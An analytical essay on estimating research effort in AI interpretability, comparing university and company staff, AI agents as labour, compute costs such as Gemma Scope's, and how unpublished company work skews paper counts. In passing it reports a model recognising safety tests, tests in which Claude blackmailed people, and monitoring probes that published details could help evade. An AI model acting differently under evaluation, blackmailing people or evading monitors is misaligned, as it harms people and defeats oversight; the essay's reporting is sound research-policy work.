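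To count university researchers properly, one could start from recent interpretability papers rather than from a list of safety organisations. One would group the papers' university authors by laboratory, then ask each laboratory who still works on the subject. The result would depend heavily on how doctoral students are counted.

In this example, 20 university groups each have one professor who spends half her time on interpretability, one full-time postdoctoral researcher and five doctoral students. Everyone else comes from McAleese's list, which has 105 full-time equivalents outside universities.

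| Weight of each doctoral student | University FTEs | Other FTEs | University share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 105 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 105 | 43% |
| 0 | 30 | 105 | 22% |

A count of the same people could therefore show universities doing most of the research or less than a quarter of it. To measure labour, it makes sense to count the time students spend on research and leave out courses and teaching. Giving students no weight could be reasonable when the question is who can lead independent projects, but it would badly understate how much research universities do.

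The rule for counting students should also apply to fellows, interns and other trainees outside universities. AI safety research fellowship programs expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. If each worked full-time for 12 weeks, they would add 460 to 580 FTEs, nearly as many as McAleese's 2025 estimate for all of technical AI safety. The real number depends on how long the fellowships last and how many fellows take part more than once.

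An FTE count also gives a new fellow the same weight as an experienced researcher. AI safety organisations have plenty of junior applicants but struggle to find senior people who can supervise them. An agenda with 20 fellows and one mentor may therefore have a high FTE total but too few supervisors, in which case funding more fellows would do little to help.

### AI agents as research labour

Headcounts work as a measure of effort only if a researcher produces roughly the same amount of research in a year wherever they work. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with limited supervision, are making this less true.

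In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, then rated the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The research organisation Epoch AI developed the scale.

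At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic also reported that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, about 13 times the number of people it employed at the end of 2025. Adding these agents to a headcount would be a mistake because some may run for only a few minutes, repeat one another's work or produce results that nobody uses, and a person still has to supervise the tasks that Claude leads.

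The numbers cover all of Anthropic's AI research and development, not just interpretability. In one week of July, about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and development went to safety. If agents were divided in the same proportion, about 3,600 would have been working on safety. The actual split may differ, because an agent that trains a model can use far more compute than one that reads code. An unknown share of those 3,600 would have been working on interpretability.

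All of these figures are self-reported. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Other companies may define an agent or a task differently, in which case their numbers would not be directly comparable.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since reviewed Anthropic's internal evidence and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't work out from the published assessment how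 many researchers' worth of labour the agents supply.

Agents could change which organisations appear to do most of an agenda's research. Suppose a company has 10 people on an agenda and universities have 20. The company's agents triple what each of its researchers can do, while the university researchers can afford fewer agents and get 25% more done. The company then has 33% of the people but supplies 55% of the effort, the equivalent of 30 researchers out of 55.

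A headcount would make this agenda look mainly academic. To correct for that, one could ask each team how long its recent projects would have taken without agents, and record how much it spent on running the agents. The time estimates would be rough guesses, but the spending would appear in the team's accounts.

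## Comparing access to compute

Two groups with the same number of researchers and papers can have very unequal resources. One may study a small open model on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), while the other has thousands of GPUs and a frontier model. The developer of an open model has published its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training.

### From one GPU to a frontier model

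Probing and steering are among the interpretability methods that need the least compute. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU with 24 gigabytes. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists that GPU at $1,300 in its comparison of hardware for academic research.

Developmental interpretability needs more compute when researchers have to train their own models. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps of well-known models on different GPUs and extrapolated to full training runs. Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, would take 18 days to train on four A100s, data-centre GPUs that cost about $19,000 each. The version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on four of these GPUs, or 77 days on eight. Each estimate is for a single run,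 and checking whether a structure forms the same way every time requires several.

The compute needed for sparse autoencoders varies widely, because a researcher can train one for a single layer of a small model or hundreds across the layers of a large one. Access is hardest for work on a frontier lab's newest models, such as Anthropic's investigations of why its models misbehaved. Anthropic keeps the weights private, so outsiders can't do this work however many GPUs they rent.

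### What Gemma Scope cost

Gemma Scope is a free collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. According to Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the team trained more than 2,000 autoencoders, counting versions with different settings. This took over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its best-known model of 2020. The approximate cost of renting that much compute follows from four steps:

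1. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and 20% of that is about 6.3 × 10²².
2. An A100 performs at most 310 trillion operations a second. If it averages half that speed, the work takes about 113,000 GPU-hours.
3. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour.
4. At that price, 113,000 GPU-hours cost about $210,000.

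Google DeepMind (2024) also put the compute at about 15% of what it used to train Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, 15% of the training compute is about 6.5 × 10²² operations, which supports the first step.

The price estimate is much less certain. It would double if the GPUs averaged a quarter of their maximum speed, and short rentals usually cost more per hour than a five-year reservation. It also leaves out salaries and storage. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal activity to disk. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, an outsider would pay about $450,000 a month to store this data, more than twice the estimated cost of the GPUs. Recomputing the data when needed would avoid most of the storage cost.

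Training a single autoencoder is far cheaper. Lieberum and colleagues could process 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips, so training on 8 billion tokens would take about a day. The same training would take roughly 80 hours on one A100, and running Gemma 2 9B to supply the data would take as much as 260 more. The next table uses the same hourly price throughout and assumes 10 GPU-hours for the probe.

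| Work | A100 hours | Rental price |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on a model with 7 billion parameters | 10 | $20 |
| One sparse autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2 9B | 340 | $630 |
| One training run of Pythia-1B | 1,700 | $3,200 |
| One training run of Pythia-6.9B | 14,800 | $27,000 |
| All of Gemma Scope | 113,000 | $210,000 |

An academic with four A100s would have to run them continuously for more than three years to match Gemma Scope, but could train one autoencoder in less than four days.

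For the second release, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as for the first, and trained over 1 trillion parameters. Neither number converts directly into compute. Some of the new tools follow features across several layers at once. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the computation for these tools grows with the square of the number of layers unless researchers find shortcuts, so covering 20 layers would take 400 times as much as covering one. The team's more efficient code makes the growth roughly proportional, so 20 layers take about 20 times as much. Even so, the team trained the tool that covers every layer only for its two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

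Free releases make it harder to compare access to compute at companies and universities. A doctoral student who downloads Gemma Scope benefits from compute that Google paid for. Counting compute by who paid for it assigns all of that compute to Google DeepMind, even if most of the resulting research happens at universities.

### Hardware in universities

In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's hardware at three out of five or lower. Of the respondents, 57% reported analysing models, while only 17% trained language models or similar systems from scratch, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack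 and word of mouth, so the percentages are a rough guide.

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics, about their 312 papers on large general-purpose models. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs. Published papers are an unreliable source for these figures. Only about 17% of the papers in the wider study gave the number of GPUs used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the author's survey answer, and 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than they had published. Some had left experiments out of the final paper.

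Averages can also mislead, because a few researchers can use most of the hardware. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), which covered companies and universities, found that 15 NLP researchers had access to 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs that all participants reported. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical researcher can use.

The evidence on how far companies are ahead in compute is mixed. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. For each paper that gave enough detail, they multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest setup by each GPU's maximum speed. Papers with a company author had 85% more capacity than the rest, after adjustment for year, conference and topic. Hao and colleagues found no strong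 relationship between GPU use and whether a paper came from a company or a university.

Different rules for assigning affiliation may explain part of the disagreement. Hao and colleagues classified each paper by its senior author, so a professor's paper with company co-authors counts as academic. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), internships and joint projects also give some academics access to computing clusters at Google, Meta and NVIDIA.

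Both studies probably miss much of the gap, since they cover only published work and mostly measure the number or speed of GPUs rather than how long people used them. Eight GPUs used for a day look the same as eight used for a year in Chen and colleagues' data. Neither study reports a separate comparison for interpretability, but Chen and colleagues have published their data, so others could match it to a list of interpretability papers.

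### Shared facilities

A researcher with eight A100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds at Northeastern University, is meant for researchers who lack the hardware to run such models. It runs large open models on shared hardware, and researchers connect remotely to read and change the models' internal activity.

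NDIF is open to the public, and registration on its website is free. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, the available models include Llama 3.1 405B, and users can load others on demand, including checkpoints. Loading checkpoints could help researchers in developmental interpretability if somebody has already trained the model and saved them. NDIF doesn't give researchers access to frontier labs' private models.

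For training new models, US academics can apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers computing time from government and companies. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run it permanently. A separate NSF programme, ACCESS, provides computing time, but its current award ends in 2027. Researchers at the most research-intensive US universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023, so shared hardware doesn't necessarily reach the researchers with the least compute.

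Only part of this capacity goes to interpretability. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes projects on crop pests, cancer treatment and robotics as well as NDIF, which uses NAIRR resources. A total of public compute for interpretability should therefore count NDIF's share of NAIRR only once.

### What companies disclose

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its new Superalignment team. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and interpretability was one of its methods. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. That month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

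Even if OpenAI had delivered all the compute it pledged, that amount could have become a small share of its total. If a company pledges 20% of its compute when it has 100 units and has 1,000 units four years later, the 20 units it pledged are only 2% of the new total.

Anthropic's figure of about 12% for safety, from September 2026, is more recent but covers only one week of AI-driven research and development, so safety's share of the company's total compute remains unknown. Neither company's figure separates interpretability from other safety work. A lab could use most of its safety compute to train models to refuse dangerous requests and very little to study their internals.

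A useful disclosure would cover at least several months, state what the total includes and list interpretability separately. It would also give an absolute amount, because a small share can still be a lot of compute. If a company with 500,000 GPUs devoted 0.1% of them to interpretability, that would be 500 GPUs, as many as 125 academics would have with four each.

### The dispute over model size

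The costs above support Delaney and colleagues' view that better interpretability techniques don't require the largest models. An academic group can train a probe or a single sparse autoencoder on its own hardware. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that extra hardware adds little to a paper's influence. Ten times as much GPU capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking, and most of the highly cited papers came from outside the best-equipped fifth. But the findings of a highly cited paper on small models may not hold for large ones.

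Researchers need larger models to study behaviours that weaker models lack. Anthropic studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises safety tests, which would be impossible in a model too weak to recognise them. Lieberum and colleagues argue that comprehensive sets of autoencoders may be necessary to explain how larger models reason step by step or learn from examples in a prompt. Researchers also need to test techniques at scale because one that takes little compute for one layer of a small model can become impractical for a large one.

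A few tests show that some findings carry over from one model to another. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced the circuits for several simple tasks in models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The same algorithms and kinds of components could appear at different sizes, even when the particular components differed. Anthropic had found in its own models that tools covering several layers at once produce simpler maps of a model's computation than separate tools for each layer. McDougall and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and got the same result.

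These results support using small models to develop methods, but they are weak evidence about frontier models. The largest model in the first test had less than 1% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, and the tasks were simple. The second test measured how well a tool works and did not examine whether two models solve a problem in the same way. McDougall and colleagues, for example, list as still open the question of whether a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters adds numbers by a method similar to the one Anthropic found in its own model.

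Academics could extend such tests by describing a mechanism in a small model, predicting what they should find in a larger one and checking the prediction on NDIF. If the larger model is a frontier lab's private model, the lab would have to run the check or give outsiders access to the weights. Researchers developing general methods can therefore make progress on university hardware, but those who need to check a particular frontier model may still lack access to it even with plenty of money and GPUs.

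## Research inside companies that is never published

A company that publishes no papers on an interpretability agenda for two years may have ignored it, or may have done work that it never published. A team may have tried and failed, got good results that managers kept secret, or moved on to another project without writing anything up. Any of these projects would have used money, researchers' time and compute, but the company's paper count would still be zero, the same as if nobody had worked on the agenda.

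To infer a company's research effort from its papers, one needs to know what fraction of that effort ends in public output. Outsiders have to estimate this fraction from staff accounts, press reports and the company's incentives.

### Public work that paper counts miss

Some company research looks unpublished only because it appears in places that publication counts don't cover. Lewis Smith and seven colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a list of research snippets on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, because they didn't think the material suited a paper. Anyone can read it, but a count of conference papers leaves it out. Delaney and colleagues also exclude research that companies share in forms other than papers.

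Delaney and colleagues found no papers on safety in systems of several AIs, although Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had published relevant work, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for behaviour such as cooperation among AI agents. The search missed such papers because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website didn't link to the paper, or the title lacked the right keywords. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge the omission, but someone who saw only the zero could wrongly conclude that the company was ignoring the subject or hiding its work.

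Before concluding that a company keeps research secret, it helps to search company websites, forums and software releases. This might take a few days for one small research agenda. If the search finds six posts with original results from a company that has four papers, the count of its public output rises from four items to ten, though a post may take a week of work and a paper a year.

### Interpretability in system cards

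In a system card, or model card, a company describes a model and how the company tested it. A card can reveal work that appears in no paper, because interpretability researchers may help test a model and then move on without publishing. If a card describes using a probe or steering, somebody at the company did at least some applied interpretability.

One example of the work to look for is Anthropic's use of steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse at recognising tests. The aim was to learn how a particular model behaves, so the work could easily have ended without a research paper. Nanda drew on it to explain his own team's change of direction, noting that simple steering had been more effective than complex methods.

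Such a description shows that the work happened but gives little idea of how much effort it took. Anthropic's researchers may have found the steering direction very quickly, while the tests and software around it could have taken months to build.

Companies also don't always publish a model card or system card when they release a model. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still none. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late. A missing card is therefore poor evidence that a company did no testing, whether with interpretability methods or any others.

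A researcher could still read every available card and record each use of interpretability, its purpose and whether any paper describes the same work. Counting the uses without a paper would give a minimum number of unpublished projects for each company. Ranking companies by this number would be risky, because a company that writes longer cards would seem to do more.

### Signs that companies withhold research

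*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence of a broad fall in published generative AI research between 2023 and 2024. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, but output also dropped notably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities have no competing product to protect, so secrecy probably doesn't explain their decline. Gaps in the database's coverage of recent papers, or some other factor that affects every institution in the data, may explain part of the fall.

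Comparing a company with universities gives a better estimate of how much of the fall in its published papers is specific to the company. For example, if a company's output falls from 100 papers to 50 while university output falls by 20%, the company would have published 80 papers had it followed the universities. Only 30 of the 50 missing papers then need an explanation specific to the company.

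*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* suggests that Google DeepMind may be withholding research for competitive reasons, or may be doing less publishable research because it now develops Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The shift away from publishable research seems to have continued. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy. Most of the original authors on the papers about AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, had changed jobs within the company during the previous year. When researchers move, their old projects may stop producing papers even if nobody is withholding results.

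An earlier Financial Times report, from April 2025, gives more direct evidence of withholding, drawing on seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of it. The scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, and two people said researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use and results that made Gemini look bad. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

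An embargo can make it look as if a company is doing less research. Suppose a company finishes ten papers a month and, from 1 January, holds each new one for six months. It publishes 60 papers that year instead of 120, then 120 the following year, even though every paper is eventually published. The effect lasts longer when research is growing. If the company's research output doubles every year, a six-month delay keeps its published output about 29% below what it would otherwise be. Google DeepMind's embargo covered only some papers, so its effect would be smaller than in these examples.

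Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting approval for papers had become considerably harder over several years. He added that he might seem from outside to have published without trouble, but he had managed it only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules. His publication record therefore doesn't show the obstacle, and less determined colleagues may have given up.

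Carlini expected Anthropic to be more open. As he understood it, the company publishes safety research because it doesn't think safety should be a competitive advantage, but it doesn't publish its work on training models and designing products. He wrote this before starting there and acknowledged that he had received special assurances.

### Conflicting accounts from staff

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in the MATS fellowship, collects accounts from several companies. The accounts from OpenAI seem to contradict each other. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote about its safety work that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, who works on interpretability there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk (risk to humanity's survival).

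Both could be right, since they described different work. French-Owen was writing about safety in general and said most of it dealt with practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to manipulate a model through its inputs. Gao's category was narrower and closer to what motivates many interpretability researchers. But Gao added that the average employee might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk.

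A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. This account is the closest to interpretability, but it may be out of date because the team no longer exists.

A senior researcher at Anthropic said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. Another leading researcher there gave a similar account in 2025 and added that teams weigh the usefulness of publishing against the effort. Even when colleagues can already use an internal result, turning it into a paper can take weeks of extra experiments and writing.

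The post *On closed-door AI safety research* concludes that frontier labs certainly keep some safety research internal. It explains why with much less confidence, suggesting that ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably account for most of it. Fear of bad publicity may be another reason. One reader commented that news articles had vilified Claude after Anthropic published tests in which it blackmailed people. A company that expects such coverage has less reason to publish a similar result from its own interpretability team.

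This evidence supports the claim that companies do more research than they publish, but it does not provide a publication rate, and none of the accounts compares agendas within interpretability. Former employees may also have had unusually bad experiences, which could be why they left or why they chose to speak.

### Judging company research by its incentives

Delaney and colleagues tried to adjust for unpublished research by considering three incentives companies might have to do each category of safety research. The first is reputation, because a good safety record may attract customers and employees. The second is regulation, which may require a company to solve a problem before selling its product. The third is usefulness, because some safety research also makes models better. For example, training models on human feedback began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more helpful.

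Mechanistic interpretability research probably has little effect on a company's reputation with customers, since most will never notice it. But it may help with hiring, because technical experts can recognise impressive work.

Regulation could give a company reasons to pursue interpretability research or to avoid it. Several governments are considering rules that would require AI systems to explain certain decisions. A government might also want proof that a driverless car ignores pedestrians' demographic details when planning for a crash. A company that understood its models well would find such rules easier to meet. But a company that hoped to avoid the rules might worry that progress in interpretability would encourage governments to introduce them.

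Researchers who understand how a network works may be able to design a better one, but nobody can predict which improvements will follow. Delaney and colleagues think the benefits could be significant.

Their alternative explanation, Anthropic's values and history, has little to do with these incentives. Their method can't test it because they left values out. They did so because they thought it was unclear how a concern about large-scale risks would lead a company to prefer one kind of research over another, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise. All three companies were founded partly to reduce such risks, so a general commitment to safety wouldn't explain why Anthropic published so much more on interpretability.

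Anthropic's history explains the difference between companies better than incentives do. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI face similar customers, regulators and technical problems, so incentives alone should have led them to publish more similar amounts, unless Google DeepMind and OpenAI were hiding much more of their work. Incentives may better explain what the teams study. Google DeepMind's team turned to more immediately useful research in 2025 and Anthropic's did the same in 2026, although both gave scientific and safety reasons for the change.

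Companies' incentives are not always a reliable guide to the research they do. Delaney and colleagues judged that companies have little reason to work on another category, building examples of misaligned models, because it could bring bad publicity, regulation and legal liability. Yet they credited Anthropic researchers with pioneering this work and expected that the company might continue it anyway.

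### The three incentives applied to two agendas

Incentives can differ between agendas within mechanistic interpretability. The next table rates two of these agendas, probes that monitor a model in use and developmental interpretability, on the three tests that Delaney and colleagues use. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from their study.

| | Probes for monitoring | Developmental interpretability |
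|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Moderate: the company can tell customers that it watches for dangerous behaviour | Weak: mainly visible to other researchers |
| Regulation | Moderate: monitoring could help to show that a model is under control | Weak: regulators are more likely to ask about the finished model |
| Usefulness | Strong: probes are cheap and can catch problems during use | Uncertain: results might help to improve training |
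| Reason for secrecy | Details could help people to evade the monitor | Strong only if results improve training |

If these ratings are right, a company probably does more work on probes than its papers suggest. Engineers may spend months making a probe fast and reliable enough for a product without finding anything new enough for a conference paper, so a low paper count would be weak evidence that the company neglects the agenda.

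A low count is more informative for developmental interpretability, since the company has little to gain by doing the work in secret. This changes if the research starts to show how to train better models at lower cost. The company would then have strong reasons both to do the research and to hide it, and it already has the checkpoints that outsiders lack. In that case, a low count could mean either almost no work or a substantial secret programme.

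Job advertisements and the hiring of specialists in a research agenda could help distinguish companies that work on it without publishing from companies that don't work on it, because these traces are harder to hide. If an academic group's former students keep taking research jobs at a company that publishes nothing on their subject, it would be worth asking them what they work on, though they may not be free to answer.

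### Whether interpretability is easier to publish

Counts of company papers miss any research that companies keep secret, but they should understate work on interpretability less than work on robustness. Delaney and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability "relatively unproblematic to publish", whereas research on robustness can show attackers how to defeat a model's protections.

If companies neglect an agenda because it has little commercial value, they also have little commercial reason to hide work on it, so a critic who suspects a large secret programme should explain what the company gains from it. Some work could still go unpublished because nobody had time to write it up, but a company is unlikely to assign many people to research it considers worthless.

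Both replies are weaker for agendas that have become useful since 2024. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, Nanda called probes a "really boring technique that actually work". Anthropic's team now investigates incidents of misbehaviour, and a full account of an incident might reveal details of a private model. Goodfire has built a business on interpretability tools.

Useful research can also become sensitive, as robustness research is. If a company publishes exactly how a probe detects dangerous requests, someone may learn to write requests that the probe misses. *On closed-door AI safety research* also gives the example of interpretability techniques that point to possible model improvements, which a company might be right to withhold because publishing them could advance competitors' capabilities.

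The usefulness of interpretability therefore gives companies a reason to do more research, which raises a paper count, and a reason to publish less of it, which lowers the count. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to pursue research on making AI systems honest and perhaps keep it to themselves. The same reasoning applies to interpretability whenever it improves a product. As a precedent, *On closed-door AI safety research* describes interviews in which people in the self-driving car industry regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. Those companies must demonstrate safety before they can put cars on the road, so the comparison would be closer if governments required similar proof for AI models.

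There is also good evidence that companies still share interpretability work. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for free in December 2025, months after the reports of stricter publication rules, and Anthropic's team published its change of priorities in 2026. Releasing tools can help a company recruit and lets outsiders do research that the company can use. General methods are therefore probably still easy to publish, while applications to private models have become harder to publish. The judgement from 2024 is still reasonable for interpretability as a whole, but it is a poor guide to the publication rate of the field's most useful agendas.

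### How the publication rate changes the totals

Even without knowing what share of their research companies publish, one can calculate how much that share could change a result. In a hypothetical agenda, companies have published 5 papers and universities 45, so companies have 10% of the papers. If universities publish all their work and every paper represents the same amount of effort, the companies' total effort, measured in papers, is 5 divided by the share of their research that they publish.

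| Company publication rate | Company effort | University effort | Company share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| 50% | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| 20% | 25 | 45 | 36% |

If companies publish between 20% and 100% of their research, their share of the effort is between 10% and 36%. Counting papers gives the 10% figure, the lowest estimate in that range.

Universities leave work unpublished too. If they publish 80% of their effort, the top of the range falls from 36% to 31%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters:

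Company share of effort = C / (C + U × r)

Here C is the number of company papers, U is the number of university papers, and r is the company publication rate divided by the university rate. Companies would supply half the effort if r were 5/45, or 11%. Someone can therefore defend the claim that universities do most of the work on this agenda without knowing r exactly. The claim fails only if companies publish their work at less than about a ninth of the university rate.

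The same test can give a much higher threshold for r when applied to real figures. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear on at most about 39% of the interpretability papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker. If their share were that high, and they did all the work on those papers, they would supply more than half the effort if r were below 64%. With the illustrative share of 11% from the earlier section, r would have to be below 12%. A better count of the labs' papers would therefore make it much clearer how much secrecy matters.

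Publication rates can also change which agenda a company seems to favour.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Company papers | 10 | 5 |
| Publication rate | 90% | 30% |
| Company effort | 11.1 | 16.7 |

Agenda A has twice as many papers as agenda B, but B receives 50% more effort. Paper counts put the two in the wrong order whenever A's publication rate is more than twice B's, which could easily happen if A produces general methods and B produces monitors for a commercial model. If we know only that each rate lies between 20% and 100%, we can't be sure which agenda receives more effort unless one has more than five times as many papers as the other.

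These calculations use the share of effort that leads to publication, which can differ from the share of projects. Suppose a company publishes 5 of its 25 projects, but each unpublished one took half as much work because the team abandoned it early. Then 20% of its projects but 33% of its effort led to publication. Using 33% instead of 20% in the first example would lower the company's share of all effort from 36% to 25%.

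### What companies could disclose

A company could narrow these ranges without revealing any results. For each agenda, it could report how many months of staff time it spent in a year and roughly what fraction went to projects that are now public. It could divide the rest into five categories: in progress, failed, awaiting approval, withheld, and finished but not written up. Counting work in progress separately is important because a new team may have published nothing only because it hasn't had time.

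Even an approximate answer would narrow the range. If the companies in the first example reported that they publish 50% to 70% of their effort, their share would be 14% to 18%, instead of 10% to 36%. A single rate for all safety research would be much less useful, because it could combine a high rate for general interpretability methods with a low one for monitoring.

Outsiders would also need a reason to trust the numbers. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that independent auditors could examine all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. Companies would probably limit what the auditors could publish, as Anthropic did when it cut material from METR's published assessment. But an auditor could confirm that a publication rate lies between 50% and 70% without describing any project.

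The post also considers a legal duty to publish safety research, but warns that companies might respond by relabelling the research as capabilities work or by investing less in it. Encouraging short research notes would be less demanding and would make it easier to release results that don't justify a full paper. Companies could also share results privately with each other, as the Frontier Model Forum tries to arrange for some safety information. This could reduce duplicated work but would leave outside funders just as uncertain.

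Universities would have to answer the same questions, because the companies' share of research depends on the ratio between company and university publication rates. For a small research agenda, a researcher could ask each university group which projects it started three years ago, how much time each took and what became of it.

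## When a small share means too little funding

An agenda that receives 2% of interpretability funding is underfunded if it should receive 5% and overfunded if it should receive 1%. Counts of papers, grants, people and GPUs can help establish the agenda's current share, but not how much it should receive.

### What an extra dollar is worth

The simplest standard assumes that every doubling of an agenda's budget adds the same amount of value. Going from $10 million to $20 million then does as much good as going from $1 million to $2 million, but costs ten times as much. As a formula:

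V = w × ln(S)

Here V is the value of the agenda's research, S is annual spending and ln is the natural logarithm. The weight w combines importance (how much success would matter) with tractability (how easily money produces progress), while S accounts for neglectedness. The value of an extra dollar is the slope of this curve, w/S, which falls as spending rises.

| | Small agenda | Large agenda |
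|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 15 |
| Annual spending | $2 million | $20 million |
| Value per extra million at current spending | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Value of one whole extra million | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Best division of the $22 million | $1.4 million | $20.6 million |

The small agenda gets only 9% of the money, but the large one is more underfunded, because an extra dollar there does 50% more good. An extra million dollars does slightly less than a million times the good of one extra dollar, because returns fall as funding grows. An extra dollar does equal good in both agendas when their budgets are in the same proportion as their weights. Reaching that point without new money would mean moving about $0.6 million from the small agenda to the large one.

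The large agenda has ten times the budget, so the result holds only if its weight is more than ten times the small one's. Calling the small agenda more underfunded therefore assumes that its weight is more than a tenth of the large one's. For example, Arb Research's ranges imply that reverse engineering has between 2 and 20 times as many people as developmental interpretability. If a researcher costs the same in both, an extra dollar does more good in developmental interpretability only if its weight exceeds a threshold somewhere between 5% and 50% of reverse engineering's. A better headcount would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether the weight exceeds the threshold.

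### When returns do not fall smoothly

The logarithmic curve becomes infinitely steep as spending approaches zero, so any unfunded agenda with a positive weight looks like an excellent investment, even if the idea is poor. The formula is therefore least reliable for agendas with very little funding, which are often the ones people call neglected.

Returns can also increase at first. Suppose an agenda with $2 million a year can't make progress until somebody spends $5 million on training a series of large models and saving their checkpoints. An extra $1 million would achieve almost nothing. Suppose also that the whole $5 million would add 6 units of value, compared with about 3.3 if it were spent on the large agenda in the table. A donor with $1 million could then reasonably ignore the smaller agenda while a donor with $5 million funds it. In such cases it makes more sense to compare whole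 projects than single dollars.

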